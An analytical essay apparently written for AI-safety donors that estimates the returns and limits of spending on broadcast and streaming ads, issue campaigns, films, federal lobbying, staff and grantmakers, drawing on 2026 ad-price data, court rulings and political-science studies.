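*Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big* (Nir 2026) cites an analyst who found that super PACs in Texas were paying more than twice the candidates' rate for ads by the second week of September. In 2024 the ratio had reached three to one by election day. An unnamed Democrat put the 2026 ratio as high as five to one.

Most of these impressions also go to people who have already made up their minds. Keys (2026), in *Kinetiq*, reports that from early September to mid-October, Republicans in Texas paid $478 per thousand impressions among swing voters, and Democrats paid $173. Compared with the September prices, these figures mean that only about one impression in six reached a swing voter.

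### What a lead of 1,000 ads costs

Nir's figures for nine close Senate races imply an average of about $1,900 per airing for Republicans and $1,500 for Democrats through the end of September. Both averages are somewhat too high if the dollar totals include online ads. At those prices, a lead of 1,000 airings costs between $1.5 million and $1.9 million.

Prices vary enormously around the average because stations charge by the size of their audience. The estimates below assume that each ad reaches 2 percent of the adults in a market. They also assume that a super PAC pays $60 per thousand impressions and a candidate $20, in line with the Senate races above.

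| Media market | Viewers per ad | 1,000 ads, candidate | 1,000 ads, super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (500,000 adults) | 10,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| New York (about 16 million adults) | 320,000 | $6.4 million | $19.2 million |

New York stations may charge less per viewer than this when no close Senate race is using up their airtime, but the gap would still be very large. In a tied House race where a lead of 1,000 ads adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of winning, a super PAC would pay about $47,000 per point in the small market and $1.5 million in New York. The small-market figure assumes that one market covers the whole district, but many districts span two or three.

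Broadcast ads cost so much in New York, the country's largest media market, because each one reaches the whole metropolitan area. Only about one viewer in 26 lives in any given congressional district. Alex Bores was running there, and the $19 million his allies spent in total would have bought about 1,000 broadcast ads at the assumed price.

A donor choosing between two equally good candidates should compare advertising prices in their media markets before looking at the polls, because the thirtyfold difference in price is larger than any plausible difference in how persuadable the two electorates are.

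### When more money chases the same airtime

A station has only so many commercial breaks in its evening news. Suppose a market has *N* slots for political ads, two sides spend *x* and *y* dollars, and both pay the same price. If the slots sell out, each costs (*x* + *y*)/*N*, and the first side's lead in ads is

*N* × (*x* − *y*)/(*x* + *y*)

If two sides each spend $5 million competing for 10,000 ad slots, a slot costs $1,000. If one side then spends another $1 million, it leads by about 910 ads. If each side spends $50 million instead, a slot costs $10,000, and an extra $1 million buys a lead of about 100 ads.

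The ratio model of the Bores race and the advertising studies can both be right if airtime is fixed, because the ads keep working while each dollar buys fewer of them.

The airtime available for political ads can expand because car dealers and other commercial advertisers can wait until after the election, which frees slots for political groups willing to outbid them. Candidates keep their legally guaranteed rate, so a super PAC can't drive an opposing campaign off the air by bidding up prices.

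The best available figures suggest that crowding has a moderate effect. In September, Republicans spent $233 million on broadcast ads in nine close Senate races, nearly twice the Democrats' $121 million. They got only about 40 percent more rating points, according to CNN's analysis in Political Wire's *Republicans Are Spending More to Get Less* (2026). A rating point is an audience equal to 1 percent of the market. Republicans thus paid about 38 percent more per point, partly because they relied on super PACs, which would pay more even without crowding.

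Rising ad prices also reduce what a large reserve can buy. Money held until October can go to the races that turn out to be close, but it buys fewer ads than it would have in August. This is less of a problem for safety donors in primaries, because most primaries take place between March and September, before general-election advertising peaks, and in most House primaries no second network is bidding for ads.

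### What NRSC v. FEC changed for large donors

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much a political party can spend in coordination with its candidates. The 2026 limits were $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. A party can now plan advertising with a candidate's campaign and spend any amount on it.

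A change in advertising rates made the ruling matter more. In March the Federal Communications Commission had given some of these coordinated ads the low rate reserved for candidates. An appeals court threw out the policy, but on 4 September the Supreme Court restored it while the case continues (Greenwood 2026, *Supreme Court Grants Party Committees Access to Cheaper Ad Rates*). Parties may lose the discount again before 2028.

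Republican House and Senate committees put nearly $56 million into coordinated spending in July and August, compared with about $6 million for the Democrats, according to *Republican coordinated campaign spending surges after US Supreme Court ruling* (Kruzel, 2026). The Republican Senate committee told allies that candidate rates had historically been 3 to 13 times cheaper than outside groups' rates. The committee had brought the Supreme Court case, so it had reason to stress the savings. The Texas figures support the lower end of that range.

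The rules on super PACs did not change for donors. An individual may give $44,300 a year to the general account of a national party committee, and corporations may give nothing (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, *NRSC v. FEC*, 2026). Each party has three such committees, including one for the Senate and one for the House, so one person can give a party $132,900 a year, or $265,800 over a two-year cycle. At a third of the super PAC price, $265,800 buys as much airtime as about $800,000 given to a super PAC.

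As with hard money, the amount this channel can raise depends on how many people give. Anthropic's seven co-founders could together give one party about $1.9 million per cycle, while a thousand employees giving the maximum could supply $266 million.

But the party decides where the money goes. A gift earmarked for a particular candidate counts against the donor's $3,500 limit on gifts to that candidate, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Party leaders want a majority, so they will spend in the closest races whether or not the candidates differ on AI. Coordinated party spending also supports nominees in general elections, while most of the contests worth a safety donor's money are primaries. A donor might still give to a party to gain its leaders' goodwill.

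The ruling may even make each super PAC dollar buy less advertising. When parties buy airtime at the candidate rate, less is left for outside groups, which then have to bid against each other for it.

### Streaming and online ads

Campaigns have begun to move away from traditional television. Broadcast and cable took about 61 percent of political ad money through 28 October, down from nearly 72 percent in 2022, according to Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026), citing TheWrap. Spending on streaming more than doubled and overtook spending on cable. In June, AdImpact forecast $2.7 billion for television delivered over the internet and $1.6 billion for Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026).

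Streaming eases the shortage of airtime in two ways. It adds commercial breaks that broadcasters don't control, and the rule on lowest rates doesn't cover it, so super PACs are at less of a disadvantage to candidates. More important for House races, a streaming service can limit an ad to households in one district. In New York, a thousand broadcast ads that each reach 2 percent of adults would average 20 viewings per adult and cost a super PAC $19.2 million. If streaming also costs $60 per thousand impressions, 20 viewings for each of a district's roughly 600,000 adults would cost about $720,000.

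Targeting also makes a campaign run out of useful viewings sooner. If a committee could show ads only to the district's roughly 90,000 primary voters at the same price, one viewing each would cost $5,400, and $1 million would pay for 185 viewings each. Targeted ads cost more than this and miss voters who don't watch streaming with ads, but even at five times the price, a few million dollars would cover everyone who can be reached. Cheaper access to voters raises the return on the first million in a House primary and lowers the amount the race can usefully take.

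There is less evidence on whether these ads work than there is for broadcast television, and it is less encouraging. In 2020 a progressive group spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump, in a randomized experiment covering two million voters in five battleground states. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues found no effect on average turnout. Voting rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A separate team removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the same election, and detected no effect on turnout or on how much users liked the candidates.

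Both experiments tested social media ads in a presidential race, where ads have the least effect. An unskippable 30-second streaming ad on a television set is more like a broadcast ad than a post in a feed, so the broadcast estimates may be a fair guide to streaming. That remains a guess until someone measures the effect of streaming ads in House races.

### Issue advertising outside elections

Issue advertising can absorb far more money than advertising in candidate races. A 501(c)(4) can run ads about AI in any month and any state, without waiting for a close race, and airtime is cheaper when candidates aren't competing for it. Other causes already advertise on a large scale. By the time political ad spending for the 2025–26 cycle passed $1 billion, advertisers had spent more than $104 million on health care and $75 million on immigration, according to Barrett Media's *Political Advertising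 For 2026 Election Cycle Already Past $1 Billion*. The Washington Examiner's *The 2026 campaign ad spending arms race is already underway* (2026) reports that only about 20 percent of the political ads aired in 2025 concerned the midterms.

A donor could spend billions on ads. At $30 per thousand impressions, showing one ad to each of about 265 million American adults costs $8 million, and showing each of them three a week for a year costs $1.2 billion.

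An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual proposes such campaigns and cites a spring 2026 Yale poll on the importance of 30 issues. AI ranked near the bottom, with 24 percent of voters rating it as important, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living. The AI networks' election ads did little to change that. Their first ads of 2026 never mentioned AI, according to an NBC News story summarized in Ground News' *AI Industry Floods Campaigns with Ads Not About AI*.

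The measured effect of televised issue ads disappeared within a day, so spending $1.2 billion on a year of ads might raise concern only slightly, and only while the ads run. Money helps more when Congress is about to make a decision. Running three ads a week for six weeks before a vote, only in the states of the ten senators most likely to switch, would cost about $22 million if those states average four million adults. Two such campaigns in a year would cost less than $50 million. There is no evidence that doubling the number of ads, and therefore the cost, would double the pressure on a senator.

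Events and ordinary politicians can also draw attention to AI at no cost to safety donors. Keys reports that concerns about data centres featured in more than 100,000 broadcast ads in the last month of the 2026 campaign. At $1,500 an airing, that is about $150 million of advertising, nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole cycle. Those ads were mostly about data centres' local effects, and a voter angry about a data centre may have no view on safety testing. Still, candidates paid for the ads because the issue already influenced voters.

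Spending on issue ads can also backfire. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had paid for influencer posts on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the network, called the ads undisclosed and deceptive in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). A safety group with a few very rich donors would be open to similar attacks if it hid who was paying.

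### Films

The Counterfactual also proposes spending on films, and compares two documentaries. *The AI Doc*, which had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, took $713,480 at the US box office, which implies about 64,000 tickets. It earned $646,020 of the total in its opening weekend, in 786 cinemas, and by the fourth day was making $86 per cinema. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media companies, reportedly reached 100 million households.

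The two numbers measure different things. People who bought a ticket chose the film and probably watched all of it, while a household that Netflix "reached" may have seen a few minutes or just the title on its home screen. Even so, if one household in a hundred finished *The Social Dilemma*, that film had about 15 times as many viewers as *The AI Doc* had in cinemas. The essay's advice to make films for streaming from the start seems right.

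Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds or contacted a legislator. The essay's best example of a film that affected policy is *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan said had influenced his thinking. That is a case of persuading one very powerful viewer, which a film can fail to do even with an audience of millions.

Returns to film plausibly fall slowly. Most films fail and a few reach enormous audiences, so a donor who funds several gets separate chances at a hit. If each has a 5 percent chance, ten films give a 40 percent chance of at least one hit and twenty give 64 percent. At an assumed $5 million each to make and promote, ten films a year would cost $50 million. A single Hollywood feature on the scale of *Barbie*, which the essay prices at $200 million to $300 million, would cost several times that. But the 5 percent would fall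 if the same few directors and AI experts had to make all the films. Donors also can't buy the Netflix promotion that gave *The Social Dilemma* its audience, because Netflix chooses what it promotes to subscribers.

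## Lobbying: how much access and attention money can buy

Lobbyists deal with legislators directly, so their work doesn't depend on a close race or on voters remembering an ad. A group can lobby in odd-numbered years, and it can use money that donors have barred from use in elections, such as Anthropic's $40 million. Organizations reported spending $5.33 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so lobbying also looks able to absorb very large sums.

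### What the money pays for

Most of the money goes to paying people. A lobbyist meets legislators' aides, finds out which objections are blocking a bill, and drafts wording that might address them. Analysts and lawyers answer technical questions, sometimes overnight because a committee is about to vote. Other staff build coalitions by persuading employers, unions or churches to sign letters and phone their representatives.

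*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains why lobbyists give so much of their help to legislators who already agree with them. An ally has many causes, and lobbyists supply free labour for one of them. The theory implies that this help has a limit, because an office that already has the bill text, the briefings and a list of likely co-sponsors can't do much with another analyst. Free labour also does nothing to win over a legislator who opposes the bill.

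Groups pay for personal contacts too. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, employed a lobbyist who had been Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff. It also hired an outside firm whose lobbyists included a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin. In January 2026, ARI added a firm whose two lobbyists on the account had never worked in Congress. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, interprets that choice as favoring technical expertise.

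### What each side spends

The Counterfactual compares $105 million of AI industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The ratio is about 340 to one. Such figures start from the quarterly reports that lobbyists file with Congress, but these two totals cover very different things.

The $105 million is the total that 11 big technology companies spent on federal lobbying on all subjects (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.3 million, Amazon $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Some of that money went to lobbying on taxes, privacy and children's online safety.

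Nobody can calculate exact spending on AI lobbying from the filings, because lobbying firms report one quarterly sum per client without dividing it by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted almost $130 million in fees to outside lobbying firms for 2025 on filings that mentioned AI or related technologies. That total includes fees for other work reported on the same filings and excludes spending on companies' in-house lobbyists.

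*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent, worked on AI at least once in 2025. This is a broad measure because the report counted data centres and self-driving vehicles as AI, and AI was often a small part of a lobbyist's job. When each lobbyist was counted once per client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the total, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

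Spending rose again in 2026:

- Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).
- In the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026)).
- Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports.

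POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but The Next Web's figures add up to $4.4 million. The two counts evidently use different methods, so the jump from $4.4 million to $7.5 million isn't real growth.

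Safety groups spend more than the comparison with CAIS suggests. Legis1 puts ARI's spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, or about $1.4 million a year. If that total counts the $980,000 in fees to three outside firms twice, the true figure is closer to $0.9 million a year. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a republished analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, reports that governance and civil rights groups typically spend in the low six figures or less. Ten such groups averaging $200,000, together with ARI and CAIS, would bring the safety side to about $3.7 million a year. The number of groups is a guess, but this estimate lowers the ratio from 340 to one to about 30 to one.

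Anthropic is hard to place on either side. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbies on, but the company also has commercial interests that a safety group doesn't share. It spent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than ARI spends in a year.

### How much lobbying changes policy

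*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) studies campaign contributions, but its puzzle also applies to lobbying. Defence companies gave about $10.6 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 elections and received some $134 billion in contracts. If contributions bought contracts, companies should have kept giving until another dollar brought in only a dollar. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes the wrong way. The paper concludes that most contributions are a form of political participation, closer to charitable giving than to investment.

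Some studies of lobbying have found very high returns. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) looked at a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. The companies they studied saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for the law. But that is an average for a successful campaign, so it doesn't show what the last million dollars added, or how much other companies spent on tax breaks that never passed.

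*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (De Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) comes closer to measuring the return on the last dollar spent. It examines universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are funds Congress assigns to a named recipient. Universities whose representative or senator sat on an appropriations committee gained an average of $11 to $36 per dollar of lobbying, while those without such a member gained approximately nothing. Yet the results were consistent with well-connected universities lobbying until another dollar brought in only about one more dollar. A lobbying budget can therefore already be large enough even when its average return is high.

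*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2016) covers failures as well as successes. Kang collected data on all the federal energy legislation of the 2007–08 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying, then fitted a model in which companies spend to raise or lower each policy's chance of passing. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance. The average return was still above 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. If a provision is worth $500 million, $1 million of lobbying earns that return by raising the provision's chance of passing by less than half a percentage point.

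A safety donor might accept similar odds. Someone who values a good AI law at $10 billion would value a half-percentage-point increase in its chance of passing at $50 million. Kang's result therefore doesn't count against lobbying for AI safety, though a donor who believes the stakes are that high should also place a high value on what research could achieve. How much to spend depends on whether the twentieth million dollars would achieve as much as the first.

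*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the broadest study of lobbying, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them, and the side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that existing policy already reflects the power of wealthy groups, and that rich and poor groups often end up in the same coalition. Money may therefore matter more than the weak correlation implies, but it seldom gets a new law passed when a donor wants it.

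Some evidence also suggests that very small budgets achieve too little. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, 2014) found that only about a tenth of publicly traded American companies lobbied, but that a company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next. They attribute this to the cost of getting started, such as learning the process and finding the right people. As a small safety group spends more, its return on each extra dollar may therefore rise for a while before it falls.

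### Contacts and access

Clients pay a great deal for lobbyists' connections to particular politicians. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by an average of 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year, even though the lobbyist knew as much about policy as before.

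*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that lobbyists tend to change subjects when the politicians they know move to new committees. It also found a clear premium for connections and less evidence of one for expertise. Both studies measure what clients will pay, which may be more than the access is worth. They also mostly cover established subjects, and in a new technical field legislators may need an expert more than an old colleague.

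In a 2016 field experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more access. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting between its members and the office about a bill. The members who would attend had all given to campaigns, but the request randomly described them as either local constituents or local donors. Only 2.4 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when the request called them constituents, compared with 12.5 percent when it called them donors. Including a slightly wider circle of senior staff, the figures were 5.5 and 18.8 percent.

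The difference is large, but it rests on few meetings. Only eight of the 64 offices, or 12.5 percent, offered donors their most senior people. The experiment also measured only access and didn't track what legislators did afterwards. For AI safety, the result is another reason to value having many modest donors, who can join a lobbyist's meeting in their own district.

### What runs out first

Legislators' attention is the scarcest input. A House member may employ at most 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the district, and the aide who handles technology usually covers several other subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady counted more than 1,000 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2025. If each met with every office once a year, the aide would have about 20 AI meetings a week. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy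 describes AI as the bucket into which Congress puts every other issue, with "a lot of motion, but not always a lot of resolution."

More money can raise a group's share of this time but can't add much to the total. The group introduces its issue at the first meeting and can answer the aide's questions at the second. By the tenth meeting in a year, the aide probably knows the group's position and is waiting for the member to decide or for a committee chair to act.

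Congress can also advance only a few AI bills in a session. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. The annual defence bill and a few other bills Congress has to pass can include perhaps three to five AI provisions that safety groups care about, and each provision needs one good draft. Paying for ten drafts of the same provision would make the coalition harder to manage.

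Former staffers whom legislators trust are also scarce. If each of the roughly 35 members who matter most for an AI bill has four former senior aides working as lobbyists, there are 140 people to hire. Many already represent technology companies and would have a conflict of interest. For a year after they leave, senior Senate aides can't legally lobby the Senate, and senior House aides can't legally lobby their old office or committee. A donor who offers higher pay may win one of these people from another client, but the legislator the aide used to work for will have no more time to meet lobbyists.

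After the midterms, Democrats will take over the committees of both chambers in January 2027, so former aides to the new chairs can charge more, while contacts with the outgoing Republican chairs lose some of their value. A safety group will still need Republican votes in the Senate, so it can't simply replace Republican lobbyists with Democratic ones.

### The cost of a full lobbying team

Suppose a safety coalition wants to visit the offices of the 35 most important legislators twice a month and the other 500 twice a year. That comes to 1,840 meetings a year. If two lobbyists attend each meeting and each lobbyist can attend five a week for 40 weeks, the coalition needs about 18 lobbyists. Another six could cover the White House and federal agencies.

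LegiList's figures imply about $373,000 of reported spending per federal lobbyist in 2025, including overheads. The budget below assumes $500,000 because the coalition would want experienced people. Outside firms' fees vary widely. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 two newcomers paid $30,000 and $40,000, while the startup Coretsu paid five firms $610,000, an average of $122,000 each. The budget uses $120,000 per firm per quarter.

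| Item | Number | Cost of each per year | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | 24 | $500,000 | $12.0 million |
| Lawyers and technical analysts | 30 | $300,000 | $9.0 million |
| Outside lobbying firms | 12 | $480,000 | $5.8 million |
| Coalition and constituent organizers | 20 | $200,000 | $4.0 million |
| Travel, events, polling and compliance | – | – | $4.2 million |
| Total | | | $35.0 million |

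This team would cost about nine times what safety groups now seem to spend on lobbying, and more than Meta spent in 2025. The numbers of analysts, firms and organizers are judgements, and a coalition with separate conservative and progressive wings would need some duplicate staff. Doubling every line to allow for both gives $70 million, slightly less than the $73.9 million that Brownstein, the second-largest lobbying firm in Washington, took in from all its clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

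At the average of $373,000 each, a $1 billion budget would pay for about 2,700 lobbyists, or five for each member of Congress and nearly a fifth of the profession. They would all be asking the same aides for time to discuss the same few provisions. A donor could still spend the money by paying lobbyists more or adding issue advertising, but advertising has its own limits and wouldn't get more meetings. Even the $35 million team would take time to hire.

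### Whether to match the industry's spending

The Counterfactual argues that safety groups need to match the industry on Capitol Hill. Matching all of the industry's spending would cost only $105 million a year. Much of that money doesn't oppose AI safeguards, so safety groups have no reason to match that part.

Many companies lobby to sell things to the government. Oprysko describes startups that hire lobbyists to pitch AI tools to procurement officials, and Truthout shows Lockheed Martin listing AI alongside hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips abroad. Other businesses lobby against AI companies. The recording industry's trade group, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. No public record shows how much of the $105 million went to resisting AI safeguards. If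 a fifth did, a matching budget would be $21 million, and if half did, $52 million.

Two fights in 2025 show how poorly spending totals predict results. The technology industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and it spent far more on lobbying than the safety groups did. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt to override state laws through Congress failed later in the year. State officials of both parties had opposed the ban, so safety groups can't claim all the credit. The industry got some of what it wanted in December, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

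The other fight was over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Counterfactual treats the bill's defeat as evidence that lobbying works, because Nvidia had raised its lobbying budget sevenfold to $4.97 million. But Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, and together they spent about $27 million on lobbying that year, more than five times as much as Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive had direct access to Trump, which a safety group couldn't have bought by hiring more lobbyists.

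Public support can achieve some of what industry pays for, especially when constituents call their legislators. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned Michigan state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Members of Congress hear from far more people, so calls probably affect them less, but spending $4 million on organizers still looks better than hiring eight more lobbyists.

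Public pressure works best on a simple question that ends in a recorded vote, such as whether to ban state AI laws. It is much weaker when a committee is deciding which models a testing rule covers or who may see the results. Few constituents follow those details, and a company's lawyers can use them to weaken a law without opposing it in public. Safety groups need enough analysts and lobbyists to take part whenever these details are discussed. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. A safety coalition doesn't need that many, but two or three people can't cover every committee that might draft such a rule.

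## Staff, organizers and the speed at which organizations can grow

The $35 million lobbying team would need 74 staff of its own. A 2025 count found only about 56 full-time advocates in all of US AI governance, along with about 200 researchers. A donor can pay for a bigger team immediately, but most of the people who could staff it work elsewhere or don't yet know the subject.

### Who works on AI safety politics

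McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 49 organizations that work on AI safety without doing technical research. Another version of the count has 45 organizations with 489 staff in total. If the American ratio of advocates to researchers holds for all of them, only about 100 of the 489 are advocates.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed 38 people on its *Team* page in October 2026, including two founders, a non-resident fellow and an assistant for its political committee. That probably makes it the largest group lobbying Congress for AI safeguards. Encode lists ten staff and has worked on federal bills and on state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The table adds figures from other groups' pages, Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education* and Axios.

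| Group | Main work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Federal lobbying and policy | 38 people, October 2026 |
| Encode | State and federal bills | 10 staff, August 2026 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and education | $3.87 million charitable budget for 2026 |
| Humans in Control | Volunteer organizing | Founded January 2026 |
| Public First network | Elections | One 501(c)(4) and three super PACs |
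| Guardrails Alliance | Elections | Super PAC with nearly $400,000 in mid-2026 |
| Center for AI Policy | Federal advocacy | Closed most operations in June 2025 |

There are fewer leadership teams than organizations because some people help lead more than one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is ARI's president and one of the leaders of Public First Action. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, he also runs the network's Democratic super PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart runs the Republican one. ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, signed the June 2026 report of ARI's own political committee, ARI PAC.

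Small teams have sometimes achieved a lot. fundsforNGOs reports that Encode had three full-time employees when it campaigned for SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety reporting by AI developers. ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices in five months with about one person in Washington. At that rate, six people could brief all 535 offices in about five months. ControlAI expects its next few hires to do at least as well as the first, which is plausible while most offices have never heard from the group.

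In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of achieving the ban within a few years. At $350,000 per person, that would employ about 140 people. The estimate covers an international campaign and comes from the people who would receive the money, so it is weak evidence about what one group could spend well in the United States.

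### What the campaign industry can supply

A donor can hire firms to make ads, buy airtime, run polls, print mail, staff phone banks and file reports with regulators. These firms have worked for many causes and don't need to know much about AI. That is why a super PAC with a few staff can spend $15 million on one race. Donors can also hire canvassers through firms, though a firm that hires thousands in a few weeks can't train or supervise them as closely as a smaller group.

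Senior political operatives are harder to hire because their value depends on particular people trusting them. A Republican senator's aide may ask a former colleague whether a bill will anger voters back home, and will take the answer more seriously if that colleague has won Republican races. Leicht argues that people in Washington are suspicious of new groups until those groups have been there for some time, recruited people with strong reputations, and tested their messages.

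The ARI staff biographies show how unevenly the safety side has recruited from the two parties. Seven of the 38 people mention service or work in Congress. Four of them served as Democrats or worked for Democrats, while only one names a Republican member, Senator John Barrasso. A new safety law will need four to six Republican votes in the Senate, so another well-connected Republican would probably help ARI more than another Democrat would.

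Good operatives are also expensive. ARI's senior vice president for government affairs earned $463,054 in 2024, according to tax filings collected by Siviq. That salary and $467,500 in fees to two outside lobbying firms made up more than a third of what ARI's 501(c)(4) spent that year.

Policy analysts are easier to train. Some of ARI's analysts came through fellowships that place graduates in government departments or policy groups. But most AI safety fellowships prepare people for research. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while The Counterfactual describes the first residency for managers, communicators and fundraisers as having only 15 to 30 places. A research fellow can learn within months to brief a congressional aide, but won't have spent a decade building up favours to call on.

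Local organizers need a different kind of trust. They have to persuade people to give up their evenings for months, which is easier for someone who already knows the local churches, unions or parents' groups. A national campaign firm can send an organizer to Iowa, but that organizer will spend the first few months meeting people.

### When money outruns oversight

Consultants often gain from spending that doesn't help the donor. Suppose a media buyer keeps 5 percent of the ad money it handles. It earns $50,000 on a $1 million campaign and $1 million on a $20 million campaign, although the larger one doesn't take 20 times as much work. The buyer has a reason to recommend another week of ads and little reason to mention that the race is lost or that a cheaper district would be better.

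Political donors learn little from results, because a candidate may win or lose for reasons unrelated to the ads. A donor who knows nothing about campaigns can't easily tell a good consultant from a bad one, even after the election. Leicht expects grifters to pursue lab employees who look to them like "gullible nerds".

A donor can reduce the problem by paying flat fees and hiring a campaign manager who earns nothing from the ads. A manager who is paid $500,000 a year and prevents 5 percent of a $20 million budget from being wasted would save twice their salary. But the manager has to come from the same small group of trusted operatives that the campaigns want to hire.

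### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers find organizations to fund, judge their plans and sometimes recruit founders for new ones. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers. The July 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* gives similar numbers, with about 30 grant staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, 13 staff at Longview Philanthropy and eight at Macroscopic, though some of these staff do other work.

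Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects each new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, moving another $1 billion a year would require 10 to 33 more grantmakers. Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient, reports that it often hires fewer people than planned, and that the money the missing hires would have moved is usually delayed by another year.

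Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, told Muehlhauser he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million. He could not see why Coefficient found it so hard to move money when the fund's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had only about 28 workers for each grantmaker, and suggested that some grantmakers might do more good if they did the work themselves.

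Muehlhauser answered that a group can have room for more money and still be a worse use of it than Coefficient's other options, or it may be waiting for a review. Creating organizations also takes far more staff time than renewing grants, because someone has to identify a gap, find a founder and help the project start.

Both sides can be right about politics, because the shortage of people holds back new organizations much more than it holds back advertising. A donor needs little help to give ARI another $5 million and none to give a super PAC $50 million, but finding a respected Republican to start a new group could take a grantmaker several months.

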